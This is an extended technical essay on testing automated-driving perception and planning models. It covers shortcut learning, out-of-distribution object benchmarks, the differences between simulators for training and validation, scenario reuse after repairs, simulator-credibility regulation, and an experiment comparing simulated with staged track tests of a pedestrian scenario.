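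Detectors, which only had to find the animals and draw boxes around them, did better. Their average precision, a score that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms, fell from about 77% at familiar places to 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident detection from each short burst of images, the score was about 85% at both. Finding an object seems to carry over to new places better than naming it, which is fairly good news for a car that brakes for anything solid in its lane. But when the detectors were set to find 95% of the animals, only about 1% of their boxes were correct, and a car that braked for so many false alarms would be unusable.

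In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. The detector had been trained to recognise elephants, but it missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. In some pictures it also stopped detecting a cup or a book that the elephant did not touch.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then moved pasted objects across 29 other images in small steps. They compared the boxes around the original objects before and after pasting, and counted a position as affected if the average overlap between matching boxes was below one half. On average, 20.6% of positions were affected. In many of these, the pasted object partly hid another object, which would make detection harder for any detector. When they kept only the positions where the pasted object covered no other object,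 the figure fell to 4.5%.

Pasting also leaves sharp edges that don't occur in ordinary photographs, which may explain some of the effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that another cause is the software that removes overlapping boxes, because losing one box can set off a chain of changes elsewhere. Their most direct evidence about context comes from a partly hidden cat that a detector labelled a zebra. The label changed to "cat" when they blanked out everything except the cat, and to "dog" when they replaced the area outside the box with random noise.

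Shetty, Schiele and Fritz applied a similar idea to street scenes, but removed objects and filled the gaps with software. They tested segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or pavement. Without the cars, the models failed to distinguish road from pavement. Cars help indicate where the road is, but a self-driving car also has to recognise an empty road. Koopman's 2018 slides show context failures with people, including one person missed next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle.

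In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether a classifier could identify the same objects from different angles. They used detailed three-dimensional models of 20 vehicles and ten street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, to generate pictures against a plain background. The classifier was Inception-v3, which Beery and colleagues also used. It identified 83% of the objects correctly in ordinary views, slightly better than its 77% on real photographs, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a serious obstacle. When the researchers chose positions and rotations at random, it identified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of pictures. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could make a correct answer wrong.

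The 3% figure overstates the problem for driving, because random rotation produces many buses on their roofs or standing on end, which few drivers ever encounter. The correct answers were also concentrated among objects close to the camera, so small size accounts for some of the errors. But overturned vehicles do occur on roads, and a test fleet would rarely encounter them. Using a second model as a check would not have helped much with these pictures. Of those that Inception-v3 got wrong, two other classifiers trained on the same photographs also got more than 99% wrong, and a detector trained on a different collection failed on 75.5%.

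Alcorn and colleagues also tried to fix these errors by adding the misclassified pictures to the training data, but this did not help much with other objects of the same class. For example, a network trained on one overturned bus did not learn to recognise overturned buses in general.

An image can also change without any change to the object or the scene. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) tested several person detectors on images with added blur, haze and other damage. Some of the haze and defocus varied with distance, as measured by a stereo camera, so that faraway parts of the scene became hazier than near ones. In some cases performance dropped catastrophically after changes that a person could barely notice.

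*Putting image manipulations in context* measured the damage by the number of false alarms that engineers would have to accept to keep detecting a person. In the worst examples it illustrates, moderate blur or haze raised this number by three to five orders of magnitude. A detector that started with one false alarm per 10,000 images would end up with between one per ten images and ten per image. The researchers chose these images because they showed the largest changes, so they show how badly a detector can fail but are little evidence of how often it does.

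### Learning from a driver's actions

End-to-end models can learn to drive by imitation, with a human driver's steering and braking as the labels. This gives them more cues to mistake for causes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a camera whose view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, but when the model drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it can't use the light to decide when to brake.

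The driver's previous action can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose a ten-minute recording at ten frames per second has 6,000 frames, and the driver brakes 20 times. A model that always repeats the previous action is wrong only in the 20 frames where braking starts and the 20 where it stops. It is right in 99.3% of frames, but it would never begin to brake on its own.

De Haan and colleagues tested this with simple control tasks and video games. In one version, they added the previous action to the input, for instance as a small number in a corner of the screen. In Pong, the model given the previous action made better predictions on held-out recordings than the model without it, but played worse.

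"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduces driving results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic-looking video game. One model received an overhead image and the car's recent path, and the other received only the image. The model with the path had the lower prediction error on held-out recordings (0.83 against 0.99). When the models drove, however, the one with the path covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, averaging 6.5 against 3.4. A developer who chose between them by their error on recordings would have picked the worse driver, although the collision figures varied a lot and Wang and colleagues did not attribute the difference to the model mistaking a correlation for a cause.

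*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticizes de Haan and colleagues for adding the misleading cue to their tests by hand. It studies a more natural version, which it calls the copycat problem, in which the model works out the previous action from a series of recent observations. This is closer to driving, where a model needs several frames to judge how fast other road users are moving.

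De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as the remedy. If someone switches the dashboard light on and off and the expert driver's braking does not change, the light is not a cause of braking. Their method trains a model that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finds the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the model act and scoring the result. Letting the model act is easy in a video game, but a car cannot be allowed to test wrong hypotheses about braking on a public road.

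### Unseen objects and wrong cues

A car may miss a handcart because its training data had none, or miss a person in yellow because it learned the wrong cue for people. The two failures look alike in a crash report but need different tests and fixes.

| | Unseen object | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A handcart | A person in bright yellow |
| Training data | No handcarts | Many people, none in yellow |
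| Test that reveals it | Put new kinds of object in the road | Change one feature of a familiar object |
| Repair | Add handcarts, or detect any solid obstacle | Add examples where the cue and the answer come apart |

Engineers can often find out why a detector missed an object by editing the image and running the detector again. If it misses a person in a yellow coat, they can recolour the coat blue. If it then finds the person, colour was the problem. If it doesn't, the cause may be the outline of the hood or the wet street behind the person. For a missed handcart, they can change the paint, the background and the light. If the detector misses every version, it has probably not learned to recognise handcarts.

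Both failures can happen together. The 2018 camera experiment kept the species the same, so it mainly tested cues. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) describes how accuracy sometimes collapses when biologists use a model in a different region, because of both new backgrounds and species missing from the training data. A car company that expands to another city has the same two problems. The overturned bus is an intermediate case, since the network's training data included plenty of buses but presumably very few on their sides.

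### Recent tests of detectors and driving models

Researchers now have several public collections of unusual road objects. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded lidar and camera data together and marked the unexpected objects in the lidar points. The collection has 72 driving sequences, according to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The researchers came across some of the objects in traffic and placed others themselves, including buckets, chairs and surfboards.

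The task is to flag points that belong to none of the training classes, and established methods did badly at it. One baseline, which combines several networks and uses their uncertainty, had an average precision of 6.9%. When set to catch 95% of the points on unusual objects, it also flagged 37% of the ordinary ones. In a scan with 100,000 ordinary points and 100 points on a bucket, that would mean 95 correct flags and about 37,000 false ones.

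Camera methods have reached much higher scores on an older test, Fishyscapes Lost & Found. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 93.1% for its own method, compared with 70.6% for a good method from 2023 and 40.3% for a 2017 method that simply uses the classifier's confidence. This is progress on that test, but it does not show that cameras are better than lidar at spotting buckets, because the two collections differ in their scenes, objects and methods. Researchers have also been competing on the older test for years, so new methods are better prepared for it than for an unknown object on the road.

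These collections mainly test whether models can detect objects outside their training classes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, notes that Fishyscapes leaves out images whose unusual object is a bike or a child. That makes sense for this aim, since models already have classes for bicycles and people. It also means a model could get an excellent score on Fishyscapes and still miss a child in a yellow raincoat.

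For complete driving systems, the closest tests are closed-loop simulations of rare situations. Fail2Drive, a benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues, includes animals crossing and fully blocked roads. *BLUE* (2026) reports that SimLingo, a driving model that works from camera images, successfully completed 55% of Fail2Drive's unfamiliar scenarios, and an improved version completed 59%. A planner with no learned parts, which received information directly from the simulator, completed 95%. Nearly all the scenarios could therefore be completed, and most of the difficulty lay in getting from camera images to the right action. The comparison doesn't show how much of that difficulty came from perception, because the learned models also did their own planning.

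*ReactBench-AD* (2026) measures how strongly driving models react when an object appears in the car's path. It covers four vision-language-action models, which combine image and language processing with driving commands, and two world-action models, which combine driving with predicting how the scene will develop. All six react weakly, often barely at all, although such models get top results on ordinary driving benchmarks.

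Its second experiment is more encouraging. The researchers gave one of the models, ReCogDrive, brief extra training on edited scenes that called for hard braking. It then reacted much more strongly, including to objects absent from the extra training and in completely real scenes, while its ordinary driving hardly got worse. The improvement in real scenes suggests that the model hadn't just learned to brake for traces of image editing. It could probably already register many of these objects, but its original training had probably included too few examples where an object in the path meant braking hard, a problem that a better object detector would not have fixed.

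In this literature, "long tail" can include situations that most city drivers have met. *SteerVLA* (2026) selects 11 categories from an existing simulator benchmark as its long-tail test, including a cyclist on the road, a car door opening into traffic and an emergency vehicle. These may well be scarce in training data, but a good score on them is little evidence of how a model would handle stranger obstacles.

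### Larger models and more varied data

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that collecting far more data does not remove shortcuts, because even very large datasets contain systematic biases. For example, adding pictures of cows on grass gives a model no examples of cows on beaches. Variety should help more than volume, but only if the data includes cases where the particular link the model relies on does not hold. Recordings from a hundred cities would not help a model detect people in yellow if none were made in the rain.

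There is little direct evidence on the effect of model size. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) tested more than 25 general-purpose models on over 2,600 ordinary driving scenes. The average scores for the four main model families were between 49% and 53%, and the small GPT-4o-mini scored 55%, compared with 42% for the larger GPT-4o. However, people did only about as well as the best models, so the questions may have been hard to answer from the images. GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026 standards. The results are a reason not to assume that a larger model will do better, but they don't show which cues the models used.

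Rising scores on unusual objects also don't show that larger models rely less on shortcuts, since a model can improve its score by learning either a better cue or a more reliable shortcut. A direct test would take the same street images, change one feature at a time, such as the colour of a coat, and compare how often small and large models change their answers. Until developers publish such results for the models in their cars, it seems wrong to assume that scale has solved the problem, though it may well have reduced it.

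Retraining results appear to have improved. In 2018, training on odd poses of 30 objects did not carry over well to other objects of the same class. In 2026, brief training on braking examples carried over to kinds of objects that were not in the examples. This may be partly because newer models start with broader visual knowledge. The 2026 task was also easier, because a car can brake for an object without naming it. Shetty and colleagues likewise found that adding their edited images to the training data made models more robust without lowering their ordinary performance.

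Edited and simulated images are attractive for this kind of repair because engineers can show any person in a yellow coat. They can also introduce new spurious features, since a model may rely on different evidence in generated images than in real ones. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) warns that training on synthetic data can worsen a model's performance in real life. A developer who adds generated people in yellow therefore needs to test the model on photographs of real people in yellow to find out whether the repair worked.

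## How using a simulator for validation differs from using it for training

A developer can use a fairly poor simulator to generate training images of people in yellow coats, because the final test uses photographs of real people. The images may help even if the coats look like plastic, and the developer can discard them if they don't. In validation, simulated tests replace some real ones, so the simulator's mistakes may go unnoticed until the car is in service.

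### Why training tolerates unrealistic images

Some developers make training images unrealistic on purpose, a technique known as domain randomization. Tobin and colleagues demonstrated it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), with a robot arm that had to find simple objects on a table. They trained the model entirely in simulation, randomly varying the colours and patterns of the objects, table and background, as well as the lights and camera position. The model therefore could not use colour or lighting as cues and had to rely on something more constant, such as shape. Tobin and colleagues reasoned that, after enough variation, a real table would look to the model like one more variation. It located real objects with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres.

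An unrealistic image can still be a good training example because its label is correct. If a simulator gives a cube purple stripes, the cube's recorded position is still accurate. Locating blocks on a table is much easier than locating objects on a street, but Lambertenghi and colleagues list domain randomization among the methods researchers now apply to automated driving.

The same images would be nearly useless as a safety test. If the model missed 3% of striped cubes under green light, nobody could tell from that whether it would miss 0.1% or 10% of plain cubes in daylight.

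### The simulator as a measuring instrument

In validation, the developer uses the simulator to measure how often the car fails, so any error in the simulator becomes an error in the measurement. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two such errors. A simulator that is easier than reality misses real failures, which gives developers false confidence. A simulator can also produce false alarms, which are failures that would not happen in reality, and these waste engineers' time.

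The two errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose an engineer could run the same 1,000 handcart encounters in simulation and on a real street, with these invented results:

| | Collision on the street | No collision on the street |
|---|---|---|
| **Collision in simulation** | 6 | 4 |
| **No collision in simulation** | 4 | 986 |

The car has ten collisions in each setting, so the simulator gives the correct collision rate of 1%. But it misses four of the real collisions and adds four false ones. If the engineers successfully fix every failure they saw in simulation, the simulated rate falls to zero, but the real rate falls only to 0.4%.

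More simulated runs can't make up for collisions that the simulator fails to reproduce. Suppose a car completes a million simulated encounters without a collision. By the rule of three, the simulated collision rate is below 3 per million at 95% confidence. To get a limit on real collisions, engineers have to divide that figure by the share of real collisions that the simulator reproduces. If the share is 60%, the limit is 5 per million. If the share is zero, no number of simulated runs can set a limit.

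Experiments that run the same test in both settings can estimate this share, but the estimate goes out of date after repairs, which is another case of the pesticide paradox. In the handcart example, the share is 60% before the repairs (six collisions out of ten) and zero afterwards, because the simulator doesn't reproduce any of the four remaining collisions.

Of the 235 simulator studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 76% try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but only 61 report more than one type of measurement, such as how well the sensor signals match and whether the car behaves the same way. They note that reducing one difference doesn't establish that a simulated test and a real one would have the same outcome. For example, a developer could make wet asphalt look far more realistic without affecting whether the model detects the cart.

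### How often rare events should appear

Developers usually want rare objects to be much more common in training than they are on the road. If one encounter in 100,000 involves a handcart, a million realistic encounters contain only about ten, which is too few for a model to learn much from. A simulator can put a handcart in half the scenes.

A test with this mixture would give a misleading failure rate and could lead the developer to choose the wrong version of the software. In the next example, version B is much better than version A with handcarts but slightly worse with everything else.

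| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with handcarts | 10% | 2% |
| Failures in other encounters | 1 per million | 3 per million |
| Total if half of encounters involve handcarts | 5% | 1% |
| Total if 1 in 100,000 does | 2 per million | 3.2 per million |
| Total if 1 in 10,000 does | 11 per million | 5 per million |

In the test where handcarts make up half the encounters, version B looks five times safer than version A. On a road where handcarts appear once in 100,000 encounters, B fails 60% more often than A. B is the better choice if handcarts appear more often than about once in 40,000 encounters.

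Importance sampling can correct for the artificial mixture, but only if the developer knows how often handcarts appear on the road. The simulator can't supply that number, because someone chose how often handcarts appear in it. The developer has to estimate it from road recordings, which may contain very few handcarts. An error in the estimate matters much less in training, where a developer can try several mixtures and keep the one that gives the best results on real images.

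### Which version the result describes

Training changes the model thousands of times, and nobody needs to know exactly how safe each intermediate version was. A validation result applies to one fixed system, including the computer it runs on.

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company. A senior engineer at a British technology company told them that a model built with PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, may behave differently after engineers convert it to run in a vehicle. Because the vehicle's computer has less capacity, engineers store the model's numbers less precisely, remove some of its connections, or train a smaller model to imitate it.

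Small differences can matter near the confidence threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a handcart that scores 51% on the developer's computer but 49% in the car disappears from the car's object list. The practitioners described running the simulations again after such a conversion; without this step, a developer would be validating a different system from the one used in the car.

### Repairing a car with its own test

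When engineers find a failure in simulation, the failed test is the best available guide to fixing it. But once they have used the test this way, passing it no longer shows how the car would perform on new tests.

Suppose engineers draw 1,000 scenarios at random from a very large collection, and the car fails 20 of them. The estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. The engineers study the 20 failures, add similar scenes to the training data and retrain the model. When they run the same 1,000 scenarios again, the car passes them all.

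The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3% only if these were new scenarios. The engineers kept working until the 20 failures had gone, so the model would have got a perfect score whether it had learned to deal with handcarts in general or only with those particular carts beside those particular vans. The true failure rate might be 0.1% if the repair is general, but it is still about 2% if the repair is narrow, because the 20 repaired scenarios are a tiny part of the collection.

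Another 1,000 scenarios from the same collection would show whether the repair was general or narrow. The car would fail about one of them if the repair was general and about 20 if it was narrow. With the narrow repair, its chance of passing them all would be about 1 in 600 million. Even 150 new scenarios without a failure would rule out a 2% failure rate at 95% confidence.

In the rerun, the car still passes all 980 scenarios that it passed the first time, so the engineers can be 95% confident that retraining has broken no more than about 0.3% of the situations that the old version handled. They don't know how many of the situations that the old version failed are still a problem, and those could make up as much as 2% of the total. The perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 2.3%.

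Even the 0.3% holds only if the engineers run the 980 scenarios just once after the repair. If they look at which ones have broken, adjust the model and try again, they have used those scenarios for the repair too.

A score can become too optimistic even without repairs. Suppose a team tests ten versions of the software on the same 1,000 scenarios, and all ten have a true failure rate of 2%. If the versions tend to fail on different scenarios, the best one will typically show about 13 failures instead of 20. The team would choose that version and report a rate of 1.3%, although its true rate is still 2% and the lower count is due to chance.

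Old tests are still worth keeping. Song and colleagues propose adding failures from the road to the scenario collection and to regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that worked before. But to estimate the failure rate, the team needs scenarios that have not influenced the software, perhaps kept by people who don't work on it.

A team can easily create new scenarios in a simulator by having a program change the speeds, positions and weather as often as they like. The details of these scenarios are new, but they are still made from the same simulated objects.

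### Shared blind spots

Suppose the handcart in a simulator has solid wooden sides. It appears in the simulated lidar signal as a dense block of points, and a perception model trained in the simulator learns to recognise handcarts by that block. Many real handcarts have wire mesh sides, which let most of the laser pulses through. If the developer validates it in the same simulator, the model will detect the wooden cart in every test, at every speed and in every kind of weather. On the street, it misses a mesh cart that returns a tenth as many points.

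Sensor models can cause the same problem. If the simulated camera never has raindrops on its lens, the training and validation images won't show any, however many rainy streets the program generates.

The problem can be worse when a model learns by trial and error in closed loop. Suppose a programming shortcut makes simulated pedestrians stop whenever a car comes within ten metres. A model rewarded for quick journeys without collisions may learn not to brake for them. Validation in the same simulator would miss this fault, because the journeys would still be quick and free of collisions.

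A separately built simulator would catch many of these errors. Suppose each of two simulators represents 10% of object types badly enough to mislead a model. If the developer trains and validates in the same simulator, no simulated test will reveal those errors. Only 1% of object types would be wrong in both simulators if their errors were unrelated, so validating in the second simulator would reveal most of the errors learned in the first. The real figure would probably be higher than 1%, because the designers of both simulators may buy objects from the same suppliers and have similar ideas about what belongs on a street.

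Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one mistake defeats several safeguards at once. In Yoshida's article *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman applies it to whole fleets, whose cars all react the same way to an event their developers didn't prepare for. He recommends full-scale rehearsals like those US airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal might reveal that the airport has the wrong phone number for an emergency room, or that its list leaves out a hospital. An exercise on paper that relied on the same list would probably miss both errors. Validating a system in the simulator used to train it has much the same weakness, because it can miss the simulator's own errors and omissions.

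### Why developers use one simulator for both

Using one simulator for both training and validation saves work. Building a simulator means modelling streets, objects, tyres and sensors, then checking the models against real measurements, and building a second would repeat much of that work. An improvement to the lidar model helps both training and validation. When a test fails, engineers can generate a thousand variations of it as training examples the same afternoon, without converting them to another format.

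Suppliers also have an interest in serving both uses. Yoshida writes that the chip company Nvidia offers its simulation tools for validating vehicles before commercial service, although Nvidia mainly emphasizes the need for vast amounts of training data. The British engineer in the interview study expects the two uses to move closer together. The engineer pointed to growing investment in world models, which learn to generate driving environments and sensor signals and could combine simulation, training and testing in one process.

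The objection about shared blind spots also applies to world models. If the world model and the driving model both learn from one fleet's recordings, and that fleet never recorded a mesh handcart, neither model has an example of one. The generated street may look real and still contain only wooden carts. The omission is harder to notice than in an older simulator, where engineers can check the list of objects for what is missing.

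Most developers probably do not need two completely separate simulators. Engineers can measure tyre and brake behaviour well, so training and validation can share those models with little risk. The money would be better spent on separate objects, sensor models and scenarios for validation, chosen by people outside the training team. Some of those objects should also be placed in front of a real car, because separately made models can still be wrong in the same way.

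### What practitioners say about fidelity

Song and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked in six countries (Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium), mostly for large vehicle manufacturers. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered nine questions, including how the company tests, what tools it uses and how it decides it has tested enough. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and identified 13 problems that reduce the value of tests or confidence in their results.

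The practitioners thought that the realism a simulator needs depends on its purpose. A simulator that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception or the timing of the hardware. For example, a planner needs only the handcart's position, size and speed, so a plain grey box will do, but a camera model needs to show how the wood reflects light, what shadow the cart casts and how it looks half hidden behind a van.

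Practitioners also said that simplified simulations may leave out objects or effects that matter on the road. Two said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce. Some mentioned 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a recorded scene from many small coloured blobs, as a more realistic method, though it still has trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape.

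Nobody described an established way to decide when a set of scenarios was complete or realistic enough. A chief engineer at a Chinese manufacturer found it particularly hard to judge the realism of simulated images and lidar points. Two people said they relied partly on experience when it was unclear how much testing was enough, and two others said that time and resources affected how much they tested. One engineering manager warned that programs which search for critical scenarios can produce unrealistic ones, and these lead to more false alarms in validation.

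Nine interviews can't show how common these views are in the industry. Seven of the nine participants came through the researchers' existing contacts, and the researchers relied on participants' accounts without inspecting the simulators or test results. The interviews also don't measure how often simulated tests give wrong results. They mainly compare different kinds of test, so extending the comparison to training and validation is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If a simulator can be good enough to test a planner but too crude to test perception, it can also be good enough to produce useful training images but too crude to measure a failure rate.

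### Rules on simulator credibility

Regulators use the word "credibility" for the question of whether a simulator's results deserve to count. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving, which its vehicle-standards forum received in June 2022 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022), break credibility down into five properties. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses the same five. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they are:

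- capability, meaning what the simulator can do and the risks of using it;
- accuracy, meaning how well it reproduces real data;
- correctness, meaning how sound its data and algorithms are;
- usability, meaning what training and experience its users need;
- fitness for purpose, meaning how well it suits the assessment and the vehicle's operational design domain.

To show that the simulator is accurate, the manufacturer compares simulated and real results on chosen measures, such as the detection rate or the moment when braking begins, and justifies how much difference it will tolerate. It also has to work out how uncertainty in the simulator's data and models affects the final result, and add safety margins where necessary.

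In the handcart example, the car stops with 5 metres to spare if it brakes at once. An error of 0.2 seconds in the simulated detection time could use up 3 of those metres, leaving 2. If the error could be as large as half a second, the real car might hit the cart, so a cautious manufacturer would not count the simulated run as a pass.

The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification and write a "simulation handbook" that documents all this evidence. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests to check the simulator. It can't approve a vehicle on simulation alone, and must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests with the real vehicle.

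One very ambitious requirement is that the manufacturer's comparison scenarios must be enough to show that the simulator will perform the same way in scenarios outside that comparison. That expectation is reasonable for a speed between two that the manufacturer has checked, but much harder to justify for a mesh handcart when the manufacturer has compared only wooden ones.

The EU's credibility rules cover how well a simulator matches reality. They don't require manufacturers to keep the validation simulator separate from the one they train in, and they have no rule on reusing scenarios after a repair. A manufacturer could therefore thoroughly document an accurate simulator and still report the perfect score from the rerun of 1,000 scenarios. An authority that asked for new scenarios would catch this, and the regulation allows authorities to request additional tests on the track or road. The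 European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March, mainly to lift the limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type per year for automated valet parking, and left the credibility rules unchanged.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products from the US organisation UL Standards & Engagement, is based on a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the same organisation, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use and environment. A developer who relies on simulated tests would have to explain in that argument why the results apply to real streets.

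The scope of UL 4600, as published by GlobalSpec, includes the effects of inaccurate or incomplete simulation models and of biased or incomplete data in both training and validation. This gives an assessor grounds to ask about blind spots that training and validation share. The standard requires an independent assessor, but Koopman, a principal contributor to it, explains in Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor need not come from outside the company. He adds that the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while people with expertise from the development team carry out the detailed technical assessment. That arrangement helps catch a missing step in the argument, but it seems less likely to reveal an object that the whole development team has overlooked.

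The UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026. It passed identical requirements in two votes because countries belong to two agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Members of the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the US, Canada and China, has no such provision. The secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules expected them to enter into force in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about one month after the vote. The January date seems more reliable because of the secretary's role in the working party.

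These rules leave much to the assessor's judgement. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise noted that the draft put significant weight on the credibility of tests and set no explicit performance figures. A manufacturer can therefore choose a simulator that suits its vehicle, but two authorities might disagree about whether that simulator is good enough.

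Two weeks before the vote, a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission had also proposed guidance allowing authorities to run some of their own confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the tools. If an authority used the manufacturer's simulator, its tests would also miss whatever the simulator leaves out, making them a weaker check than tests on a track or in a separate simulator.

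Much of the practical detail is still under discussion. The UN working party was due to receive a revised version of its guidance, which covers simulator credibility, in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A separate workshop in May considered how to use virtual testing in vehicle regulation more widely. Its participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills of auditors, among other points, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

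## Experiments that compare simulated tests with real ones

Researchers call the difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart the reality gap. The most direct way to measure it is to run the same test in both settings, although the real run takes far more time and money.

### A hesitating pedestrian, simulated and staged

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, on a right turn where a pedestrian was crossing. They first ran the tests in a simulated copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, built from lidar and camera recordings. They then repeated some of the tests at the site itself, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

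The pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. Three numbers defined each case: the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). A program drew these numbers at random, ran the simulation and recorded how close the car's centre came to the pedestrian's. A case was safe if this distance stayed above 2.5 metres, as the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe.

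The researchers chose seven cases for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation, three were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases ("marginal"), and two were safe and surrounded by other safe cases. They left out a group of unsafe cases with long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. About eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and another half day doing around 25 runs. Someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so the timing was never exactly as planned.

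| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

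Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe (93.3%).

With so few runs, both percentages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91% for the first and 68% to 99.8% for the second. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent, and the eight runs of unsafe cases repeated only two cases. Still, the simulator provided some information. If its results had been unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven would have occurred less than 1% of the time.

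The simulator could miss most real failures even though 93.3% of the runs it rated safe (14 of 15) were also safe on the track. If the track results held for all 1,294 cases, 16 of the roughly 26 cases that were unsafe in simulation would be unsafe on the track, and so would about 85 of the other 1,268. The simulator would then have flagged only 16 of about 101 real failures, or 16%. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately picked some of the safe cases from near the unsafe ones. But one unsafe run in 15 is too little data for a reliable estimate, and the confidence interval for that rate alone would allow a share anywhere from about 4% to 88%.

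The third marginal case had one of the largest distances in simulation, 5.85 metres, yet in one track run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. A developer who looked only at the simulated distance would have considered this case slightly safer than "Safe 1". It was marginal because small changes in timing led to unsafe cases, and the timing varied on the track.

The researchers replayed the logs to find likely causes for the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, where Apollo kept switching between yielding and going first, and one to prediction, where it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The sixth, which ended in the collision, involved perception. Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car crept forward into it. Another unsafe run of the same case was a planning failure, so the one simulated run of this case can share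 a cause with at most one of the two, even though all three runs count as agreement.

### Simulators that disagree with themselves and each other

Some of the difference between simulation and track came from how the track tests were staged. For example, the dummy was started by hand. To separate this from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues used the recordings of four track runs to work out when the dummy had moved, then simulated those runs with the same timings. They repeated each simulation five times with identical settings.

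The researchers then compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which gives the worst mismatch between two paths in metres or seconds, and dynamic time warping, which gives the average mismatch. The worst mismatch between the track and the simulations was 5 to 11, and the average was 0.9 to 1.4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model driving slightly uphill. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to produce similar-looking runs but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

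The five identical simulations also differed from one another, with a worst mismatch of 1.1 to 3.7. The simulator always gives the same result for the same input, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Software engineers call a test flaky if its result can change between identical runs.

Flakiness matters most for cases near the limit. Suppose a simulated handcart test ends in a collision 20% of the time. An engineer who runs it five times has a 33% chance of seeing only passes, and needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. A search that runs thousands of different cases once each will therefore miss many that fail only sometimes. Repetition doesn't help with an error that occurs in every run, such as a car that always turns too sharply.

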